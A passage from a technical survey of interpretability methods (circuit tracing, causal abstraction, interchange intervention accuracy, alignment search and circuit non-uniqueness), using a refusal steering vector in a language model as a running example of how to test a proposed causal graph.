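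Researchers also disagree about whether learned features are better units than the network's own. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features beat neurons on their measures, and Marks and colleagues found the same for sparse autoencoder features. But in a separate part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features matched the variables of a proposed algorithm no better than the raw coordinates of the activation did. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be small too.

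A graph that is right for one prompt may not hold for another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. A developer who traced a refusal on one prompt might likewise find different harm features on another, and would have to decide whether they represent the same concept.

Edges that apply to every prompt would solve this, and the transcoder's weights provide some. But because millions of features write to the same residual stream, many pairs have large weights even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filter out these pairs using how often features are active at the same time, so the graph again depends partly on co-variation. The filter can also remove real inhibitory links, since a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active alongside it.

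Circuits found over a whole dataset average out differences between prompts, but they depend on which prompts the dataset contains. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was faithful to the task used to find it, but not to a second task. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of the two tasks was faithful to both. So finding a circuit that is faithful on a mixed set of refusals would not show that the model has a single refusal mechanism.

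*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a more direct check. It finds a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and keeps only the components that recur in a chosen share of them. For the refusal vector, a developer could group the prompts by kind of harm, run the check on each group, and see whether the estimate of harm appears in every one.

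## Testing a proposed graph by swapping internal states

Causal abstraction starts from a proposed explanation, whereas circuit tracing starts from a network's components and leaves researchers to work out what they mean. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named variables, such as "estimate the harm, then refuse if the estimate is high", and says which part of the network holds each variable. The algorithm describes the network if intervening on a variable in the algorithm gives the same result as intervening on the matching part of the network.

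Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network and H is the algorithm. L_i is the network after an intervention i, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Run gives the resulting values of all the variables, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω covers.

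*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation alone does not specify where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, requires a separate group of neurons for each variable in the algorithm.

### A swap in the equality task

A common test case is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to study abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The input is a list of four objects, and the output is

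(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results.

For the base input (a, a, b, c), the left equality is true and the right one is false, so the output is false. For the source input (a, b, c, c), the left equality is false. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base input but gives one variable the value it has on the source input. Replacing the left equality's value this way makes both equalities false, so the algorithm predicts that the output becomes true.

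The researcher then makes the same swap in the network. Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network whose first layer has four neurons:

n₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), n₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

n₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), n₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The sum n₁ + n₂ is the distance between the first two objects, and n₃ + n₄ is the distance between the last two. If we call these distances p and q, the remaining layers compute

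y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

The network answers true if y is zero. Its answer is correct unless neither pair matches and one distance is more than 199 times the other.

Let a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4. The base input gives neuron values of (0, 0, 0, 2), so y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the answer is false. The source input gives (0, 1, 0, 0). Copying n₁ and n₂ from the source into the base run gives (0, 1, 0, 2). Now p = 1 and q = 2, so y = max(0, 1 − 2.97) = 0 and the answer is true, which matches the algorithm's prediction.

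Suppose the researcher had proposed that n₁ alone holds the left equality. Copying n₁ would replace 0 with 0, so the answer would stay false and the swap would fail. With (b, a, c, c) as the source, n₁ would be 1 and the swap would succeed. This proposal would therefore get a middling score over many pairs.

That score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (pairs where the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's) / (all pairs tested)

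A true-or-false task needs a baseline, because if half of the swaps are supposed to change the answer, swaps that do nothing will score 50%.

Causal scrubbing, a related test that Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces activations with values from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. In the equality network, for example, a researcher could replace n₃ and n₄ with values from any other input whose last two objects differ. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

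### Searching for the right coordinates

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained for the equality task found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm. Rotating the activations of a hidden layer revealed a match.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses an alignment map φ, an invertible function that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates, and reserves some of these coordinates for each variable. A swap then has three steps:

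1. Apply φ to the base activation and to the source activation.
2. Copy the variable's coordinates from the source into the base.
3. Apply the inverse of φ, put the result back into the network and let the later layers run.

For a rotation, the new activation is

h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

where the rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each reserved coordinate. Suppose an activation has two numbers and R is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). A base activation of (1, 0) has a coordinate of 0.6 along this direction, and a source activation of (0, 2) has 1.6. The swap adds the difference of 1 along the direction, which gives (1.6, 0.8). The part of the base activation perpendicular to R stays the same.

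To train the map, the researcher minimises

loss = −Σ log p_φ(y* | base, source)

Here y* is the algorithm's output after the swap, and p_φ is the probability the network gives that output after the same swap. The sum runs over the training pairs. The network's weights stay fixed, so only φ changes. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) describes this as using the algorithm as a source of supervision.

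The training objective rewards any map that makes the swaps produce the right outputs, whether or not the network uses the variable. The choice of allowed maps is therefore crucial, as another example from Geiger and colleagues shows. Their circuit computes the left equality, d₁, and the final answer, d₂, from the four objects. The output copies d₂, so d₁ has no effect on it.

A map can nevertheless re-express the pair (d₁, d₂) as (d₁, whether d₁ equals d₂). The second coordinate always equals the right equality. For the base input (a, a, b, c), d₁ is true and d₂ is false, so the new coordinates are (true, false). Copying the left equality from (a, b, c, c) gives (false, false). Converting back requires a d₂ that differs from d₁, so the map sets d₂ to true and the output turns true.

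Every such swap succeeds, although the circuit's output never depends on d₁, because the connection comes from the map itself. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would really want to say that the circuit implements the algorithm.

### Any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions. The theorem covers interventions that use values from real inputs, which are the ones researchers test in practice.

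| Assumption | Meaning | Is it realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | A numbered list, possibly endless, could contain every input | Yes for text and digital images, but not for arbitrary real numbers |
| Injective layers | Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer | Proved for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding; no exceptions among 1.28 million inputs to a trained equality network |
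| Surjective outputs | At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes it the clear winner | Usually, although a language model may have tokens it can never rank first |
| Matching order | The network has room to give each variable its own coordinate, in the order the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer | Usually, for a small algorithm and a large network |
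| Correct answers | The network solves the task when nobody intervenes | It depends on the network |

The proof effectively constructs a huge lookup table. The map converts each activation into coordinates, each of which uniquely encodes the whole activation. Because different inputs produce different activations, any one coordinate determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

Swapping a coordinate combines a code from the source input with codes from the base input. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can convert it back into any unused activation. The proof uses an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Such an activation is always available because there are only countably many combinations, but uncountably many activations lead to each answer.

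In the equality task, the swapped coordinates would contain codes for (a, b, c, c) and (a, a, b, c). The table lists "true" for this combination, and the map supplies an activation that makes the network answer "true". The network does not need to compare the two equalities, because the table already contains the result.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this with three kinds of map. The simplest assigned variables to individual neurons. The linear maps were rotations or reflections, as in standard DAS. The nonlinear maps were reversible neural networks of adjustable size.

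On a small network trained for the equality task, linear maps worked well in the early layers but much less well in the third. With a large nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was close to perfect in every layer, so the weaker linear result in the third layer does not show that the equalities are available only early in the network.

Even in networks with random weights, which cannot do the task, the most complex maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in the best of five runs. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network gives correct answers. High scores are still possible because IIA measures only the output after a swap, and a complex enough map can set the activation to one that produces the expected output.

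The effect was stronger in language models. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the names task, where a model has to identify who receives an object. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Swapping that variable should make the model output the other name.

Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, but less accurately than with the untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the activations of these small models become too similar for the map to extract the necessary information.

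For the largest model, the search was repeated at different stages of training. The model started to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later, and the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

The clearest experiment used networks with a known algorithm. Let P, Q and R each say whether a pair of objects matches. The task is to compute

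(P and Q) or (Q and R)

One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", then checks whether either is true. Another computes "P or R" and Q, then checks whether both are true. The two always give the same answer for the same inputs, so comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart.

Sutter and colleagues trained two networks, each to use a different algorithm internally. With linear maps, the correct algorithm had near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) from the second layer on, while the wrong one scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With the more powerful nonlinear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks, so the scores no longer showed which algorithm each network had been trained to use.

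### Why a perfect map may fail on new inputs

The lookup table in the proof requires complete knowledge of the network and every input. It provides no rule for inputs not in the table, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. The proof therefore does not establish whether a learned map works on new examples.

In the main names experiment, the learned maps worked on new sentences, but these contained names that the maps had seen in training. Sutter and colleagues also ran a test on the largest model with entirely different names for training and testing. The nonlinear map failed on the random network but still had perfect IIA on the trained network, where a linear map did reasonably well.

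The theorem implies that a high score can be meaningless, but testing on a suitable set of held-out inputs distinguished the trained model from the random one, even with a nonlinear map. This is probably the most useful result for developers. It does not prove that the trained model uses the proposed algorithm, since another algorithm might generalise equally well. In small networks, researchers can count all such alternatives.

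A low score can be misleading too. One of five additional versions of the largest model solved the names task, but the search found no map for it, not even a nonlinear one. Sutter and colleagues suspect they had not trained that map well enough. In another case, the training loss stayed flat for about 2,000 steps before suddenly dropping, so a researcher who stopped early would have missed the alignment.

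### How far to trust linear maps

One response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a chosen class of maps, and argue that this choice is best studied through generalisation and prediction. In 2025 they knew of no work showing that a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable nonlinearly.

Sutter and colleagues are less confident in this restriction and cite evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly. Part of the disagreement is about terms. Both papers discuss work by Engels and others, in which language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Sutter and colleagues call this representation nonlinear, while Geiger and colleagues call it linear but multidimensional. A linear map can isolate the plane containing the circle only if the researcher reserves two coordinates for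 it.

The linear results in the names task fit the intuition that linear maps reveal more about the network. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally, and their linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy. Such a map may have learned part of the task.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can create a false connection. Activations may separate inputs into two groups along one direction in activation space, while moving them along another direction changes the output. An alignment map can link these directions even if the network never uses the first to control the second.

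Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first, g, is −1 if a sentence is about a man and 1 if it is about a woman. The second, n, determines the verb: a negative value produces "is" and a positive one produces "are". Both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" have n = −1, since each has a singular subject. Now re-express the activation as

u = g, v = n − 2g

The sentence about the man has u = −1 and v = 1. Copying u from the sentence about the woman changes u to 1 and leaves v at 1. Converting back gives g = 1 and n = v + 2g = 3, so the network writes "are". The map alone creates this apparent effect of gender on whether the verb is plural.

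If g were the estimate of harm and n the tendency to refuse, a developer could find an apparent influence chain in a network that does not connect the two. Dormant pathways, which become active only under intervention, are a related problem that also affects steering.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if the two groups are far enough apart along the first direction and each group is compact enough. They prove a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions. In experiments, they used a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates. On Pythia-1B, this produced a strong false effect of gender on the verb, larger than a rotation alone could produce.

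The second case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. When adding 27 and 64, a model might store the need to carry a one in an internal variable. Replacing that variable's value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Earlier work had used rotations to look for this variable in Llama-3.1-8B and failed to find it, but the slightly more flexible map found coordinates that passed the swap test.

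Sutter, Yao and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the model uses these coordinates to carry:

- Removing both of the coordinates' dimensions hardly affected addition. Accuracy went from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. Other components might have compensated, so this is not conclusive.
- The same method could use the carry signal to add or subtract amounts other than 10. The size of the change therefore depended on the map they trained.
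- Ordinary prompts lay in the wrong places. The researchers moved activations to points across the two-dimensional space and recorded how the answer changed. Prompts with and without a carry were clearly separated, but both groups lay in a region where the answer did not change.

For comparison, Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested a real grammatical connection, in which a plural subject requires a plural verb. Singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produced the matching verb. A developer can make the same plot for harmfulness and refusal. The method is limited, though, because it lacks a complete formal definition of when two directions are causally unrelated.

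Another option is to limit how much a map can stretch activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one alignment can exist between the same two causal models, and uses linear maps that never lengthen a vector. This limit would exclude the map in the gender example but not every false connection, since it still allows rotations, which don't change a vector's length.

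### Combining several partial algorithms

Most proposed algorithms fit a network only partly. If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm might describe the network well on most inputs or be misleading on all of them. Pîslar and colleagues propose assigning different inputs to different algorithms.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. The network might first add X and Y, Y and Z, or X and Z. For each possibility, they used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the partial sum at every layer. They could find the three separate numbers up to layer 4, and only the total by layer 11. In between, no informative algorithm fitted perfectly, although adding X and Y first fitted better than the other orders.

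One algorithm had perfect IIA at every layer. Its only internal variable is the total, X + Y + Z, which it copies to the output. This algorithm says nothing about how the network adds, so Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial. They define the strength of a combined explanation as the share of inputs that it assigns to a nontrivial algorithm:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm) / (all inputs)

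The procedure for building a combined model first tests swaps between every pair of inputs. For each algorithm, it then forms a group, starting with the inputs whose swaps succeeded most often and adding more until the IIA would fall below a chosen threshold. It keeps the largest group, removes that group's inputs and repeats with the rest.

Combining algorithms gave stronger explanations at high IIA thresholds. In a second task, GPT-2 Small evaluated 64 logical expressions. When the required IIA was 100%, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs in one comparison, while a combination covered 75%, and another combination covered 88%. At a threshold of 80%, single algorithms already covered every input, so combining them made no difference.

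The method shows which inputs an explanation covers, but it groups them by whether their swaps succeeded rather than by a rule stated in advance. With enough algorithms to choose from, some inputs will fit one of them by chance. A developer who found that a model handles requests about weapons differently from requests about fraud should state this as a rule, then test it on new requests of both kinds.

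### A swap test for refusal

The trivial algorithm is also a risk when testing refusal. If the only internal variable is "will refuse", swapping it will change the answer whether or not the model estimates harm. A better algorithm has two variables, such as the estimate of harm and whether the prompt contains a jailbreak, and refuses only if the estimate is high and there is no jailbreak. It predicts that raising the estimate of harm will cause a refusal on a plain request but not on a jailbroken one. A graph that connects harm directly to refusal would wrongly predict a refusal on both.

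The developer should choose the class of alignment maps, the layer and the number of reserved coordinates before seeing any results. Otherwise, they can keep making the map more powerful until the algorithm fits. Linear maps are a sensible default when there is reason to expect a linear representation, but the developer should report linearity as an assumption.

Researchers should then run the same search, with the same data and training time, on a network with random weights. If the IIA is equally high there, the score provides no evidence about what the trained network learned. Sutter and colleagues also mention an earlier control, from research on classifiers, that measures how well a method can memorise arbitrary labels. Neither control rules out parasite features, because a trained network can contain a real direction for harm and a real direction for refusal without connecting them.

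The held-out data should differ from the training data in more than wording. New sentences about the same weapons would be a weak test, just as new sentences with familiar names were. The developer could instead train the map on requests about weapons and fraud, then test it on requests about poisons.

Researchers should also hold out whole types of intervention from training, because a map that has memorised the correct output for each kind of training swap can't be expected to succeed on a new kind. For example, they could train the map on swaps that change only the estimate of harm or only the jailbreak variable, then test it on swaps that change both. In the equality task, they would train on swaps of one equality at a time and test on swaps of both together.

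Finally, the developer should report IIA for both the model and the random network, using a range of maps from single neurons through linear maps to nonlinear ones of increasing size. A high score that appears only with a large nonlinear map is weak evidence, especially if the random network scores almost as well. A linear map that works on new kinds of harm and new types of swap, but fails on the random network, is much better evidence that the model has an internal variable for harm that affects refusal.

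## Checking how many other graphs pass the same tests

When a proposed graph passes a test, other graphs may pass it too. In a very small network, researchers can try every candidate and count those that pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks trained to compute logic gates. Its main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

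They searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that always gave the network's answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by choosing which of its activation values count as 0 and which as 1. This produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. In the algorithm-first search, they wrote down two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

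These explanations do not all describe different mechanisms. The 85 circuits include every circuit that works, even those that contain a smaller working circuit. The interpretations also only had to fit the activations that ordinary inputs produce. In another XOR network, a single circuit had 24 interpretations, two of which differ only in the output gate. If p and q are the neurons in the last hidden layer, one computes "not p" and the other "q and not p".

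The four possible inputs give (p, q) values of (1, 1), (0, 1) or (1, 0), and both gates return the right answer for all of them. The gates disagree only at (0, 0), which none of the inputs produces. A researcher could create it by running the input (0, 1), where p = 0 and q = 1, and copying in q = 0 from a run on (1, 1). The output would be 1 under the first interpretation and 0 under the second, so this swap would rule out at least one of them. The 159 mappings are stronger evidence of non-uniqueness, because each had already passed every swap of a single variable.

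As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds because Méloux and colleagues skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

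Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The number of explanations fell significantly as the gates increased from one to four, but not beyond that. Training on noisy inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate the circuits in its wide early layers, but found 3,209 valid circuits in the small final part. Any working circuit in the early layers could connect to any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

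### How circuits vary with prompts and settings

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, so they repeat the search under different conditions and compare the results. They usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33.

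In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this for circuits found with edge attribution patching and its variants in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

| What changed between searches | Mean overlap | Prompts where the circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same dataset, allowing repeats | 0.561 | 44% |
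| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Part of this variation is present even without approximation. In GPT-2 small, exact patching of each edge produced effects whose standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Changing the settings had larger effects. On a task where the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, two settings gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.086, although both circuits disagreed with the model about equally often (on 19% and 20% of prompts). The circuits had 28 and 10 edges, so their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36. On the names task, the overlap fell as low as 0.071, but those circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so neither is a good explanation of the model.

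Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. They recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean overlap is at least 0.8.

A better estimate can remove some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, refine integrated gradients by multiplying the gradient at each step by the activation's change during that step, instead of the average gradient by the total change:

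score = Σ_k ∇m(x_k) · (a_(k+1) − a_k)

Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and then stays constant in the second, where the gradient is 0. This formula gives its true contribution, 2, while integrated gradients give 1. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the new score produced circuits that overlapped at least as much across samples, and often more.

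It did not remove the differences between phrasings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for choosing singular or plural verbs fell into two groups depending on the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Wu and colleagues argue that, because people can phrase a task in countless ways, a complete circuit for it may be unattainable, and an intervention tested on known templates may not work on new ones.

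### When different edges do the same job

Low overlap alone does not show that two circuits use different mechanisms. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task, where the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must produce "D". They drew the words from four frequency ranges, plus a mixture of all four, and extracted 75 circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

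In the largest model, circuits for different frequency ranges had an average overlap of 0.37. But the edges found for only one range raised accuracy on the other ranges by 97% as much as on that one, and by at least 81% as much in every model. When the researchers repeated the search on the same range, only 21% to 27% of the largest model's edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the other runs' prompts.

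To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small models to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Ordinary language models also seem to use different mechanisms for the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. Circuits found on one variant often failed on the other, and in some pairs neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. A developer who obtains two different graphs should therefore test each on the prompts used to find the other before treating them as rival mechanisms.

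The strictness of the test affects how many graphs pass. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this practice raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### What a rival graph costs a verifier

If two graphs pass every test and only one routes the behaviour through the intended concept, the tests have not verified the chain. For example, two graphs could describe the refusal vector. In graph 1, the vector raises the model's estimate of harm, H, and a high H causes refusal. Graph 2 has the same arrows, but the vector also raises a state, D, that directly promotes refusal words, so the model refuses if either H or D is high. Ordinary requests never raise D.

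| Test | Graph 1 | Graph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Complies | Complies |
| Harmful request | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless request, H raised by hand | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful request, H lowered by hand | Complies | Complies |
| Harmless request, vector added | H rises; refuses | H rises; refuses |
| Harmless request, vector added, H lowered by hand | Complies | Refuses |

After the first five tests, the developer knows that both links of the intended chain are real, since the vector raises H and H can cause refusals. But the vector might not need H, because in graph 2 it would cause the same refusals through D. More tests like the first five would not settle this, so the developer needs the last test, which combines the vector with an intervention on the mediator.

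### Searching for rivals and separating them

The example suggests a procedure:

1. Search for rival graphs using new samples of prompts, different settings and methods that deliberately look for alternatives.
2. Keep the graphs that pass every test so far, using thresholds set in advance. Treat graphs as the same if they differ only in ways that the stated equivalence class allows.
3. Report only the claims on which all the remaining graphs agree.
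4. Write down what each graph predicts for every intervention that is practical to run. Choose one that divides the graphs as evenly as possible, run it, and return to step 2.

If eight graphs remain and each intervention rules out half of those left, three interventions leave one. The developer can stop earlier if the vector works through the estimate of harm in all the remaining graphs or in none of them. However, the search could have missed a graph that differs on this point.

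Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, provide a method for the first step. They train a mask that selects edges, then train another with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit, R:

loss = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap(R)

L_fidelity is low if the circuit performs the task on its own, L_sparsity is low if the circuit has few edges, and L_complete is low if the rest of the network fails at the task. L_overlap(R) is the sum of the selection probabilities of the edges in R, divided by the total number of edges.

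On the names task in GPT-2, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both were 100% accurate, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms for the task coexist in normal operation, but another of their results makes this less certain. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of guessing. If the second circuit worked independently inside the full model, the model should still have managed the task. The second circuit may depend heavily on the few shared edges, or the other edges left in the model may interfere with it.

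Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of 20 such circuits, only 11 appeared in all of them. Those 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy, and three of them reached 86.7%. But removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so even an edge that every circuit shares may be dispensable.

Sometimes the shared edges are not enough to perform the task. In the study by Makou and colleagues, edges common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. When several edges can do the same job, different searches keep different ones, so none of them appears in every condition.

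The developer should therefore compare what the graphs imply about concepts, as well as their edges. Two graphs might represent the estimate of harm with different neurons and share no edges, yet both imply that restoring the estimate removes the extra refusals. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges found in most of them, which is a sensible way to reduce noise. But a majority can't settle which route the vector's effect takes, because the chain remains unverified if even one graph that passes the tests bypasses the estimate of harm.

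Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how an intervention can separate two explanations of the same result. In a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons might hold information about the particular question, or supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs for every question. Replacing their values with those from other questions about capitals would change the question-specific information but leave a constant signal nearly the same. The replacement had almost no effect, which supports the constant-signal explanation.

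The choice of prompts also affects how many rivals pass. In a second experiment, Yavuz asked questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" and patched 12 neurons to shift the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each shift the model's preference on 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third.

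Such alternatives existed for 13 of 15 questions where the model was less confident, but only 4 of 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this is only suggestive. The difference makes sense because many small changes can change a borderline answer. A developer testing a refusal vector should include requests that the unsteered model clearly answers, not just those it nearly refuses.

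### Whether the explanation has to be unique

Several explanations of the same behaviour can be correct at different levels. One graph might show attention heads passing information about a request, while another shows an estimate of harm causing refusal. In their enumeration study, Méloux and colleagues avoid counting such compatible explanations as rivals by fixing both the behaviour and the type of explanation. The rival explanations they find propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

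The choice of level also determines which graphs count as different. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits made of whole components recur across prompts but look much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary between prompts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* measures how interchangeable the internal representations of different models are. In its test of six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number exactly once, the score averaged 0.43 between different algorithms that sort the list, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The sorting algorithms could reasonably count as one explanation for some purposes, but Graphs 1 and 2 have to be counted separately because the developer's claim holds in only one of them.

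Méloux and colleagues note that incompatible theories also coexist in physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but predict the same experimental results. This is a good reason to accept rival graphs that no intervention could tell apart, but not ones that the developer hasn't tried to tell apart.

Another view is that an explanation needs only to predict and control behaviour and doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over distributed alignment search, which critics said could misrepresent a network by activating dormant pathways. Its defenders replied in part that the resulting explanations still allowed prediction and control. As with proxy tasks, this may be enough on familiar requests, but in new situations control can depend on the route the influence takes. If a jailbreak lowers the estimate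 of harm, graph 1 predicts that the steered model will comply, while graph 2 predicts that it will still refuse.

Networks with a handful of neurons may also be a poor guide to language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at larger scales, but argue that someone would need to show why. Their multi-gate experiment gives some support to the idea that it would, since language models learn a vast number of tasks, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Later studies found several working circuits for the same task in pretrained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Makou and colleagues' results suggest that many such circuits are variants of one mechanism, while the failures of transfer between task variants suggest that some are not. None of these studies could list every possible graph, so the number of distinct mechanisms that would pass the same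 tests in a language model remains unknown.

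## Testing whether a steering intervention works as intended

Graphs 1 and 2 gave different predictions for only one test, in which the developer adds the refusal vector and lowers the estimate of harm in the same run. Testing any steering vector requires a combined intervention like this, and checks that make the result harder to misread.

Suppose the developer claims that the vector pushes a harmfulness variable H, that H raises a refusal variable R (the model's internal tendency to refuse), and that R raises the refusal score. The score here is the log-odds of refusing, which is the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying. The test has seven steps:

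1. Before running the model with the vector, use the graph to write down how much R, the refusal score and every other variable in the graph should change.
2. Run the same prompts with and without the vector, and record the total effect on the refusal score.
3. Run the prompts with the vector again, but hold R at the value it had without the vector. Any change in the score that remains has bypassed R.
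4. Measure the effect on other concepts. Variables downstream of H in the graph may change, but a change in any other variable counts against the graph.
5. Vary the strength of the vector, including negative values, which should lower the score.
6. Replace the vector with random vectors of the same length.
7. Repeat the test on kinds of prompt that played no part in building the vector or the graph.

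To hold R fixed, the developer has to restore it at every layer and token position where the model represents it, then confirm that its measured value matches the run without the vector. Restoring R only at layer 16 may not be enough, because the residual stream carries the vector to every later layer and layer 17 may raise R again. Once the two runs generate different words, R no longer has a baseline value for the same text. The developer can avoid this by measuring the score at the first token of the answer.

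### A numerical example

Suppose a push of 1 on H raises R by 0.8, and each unit of R raises the refusal score by 1.5. The push also raises C, a general tendency towards caution, by 0.5, and each unit of C raises the score by 1.2. If the influences add up, the total effect is

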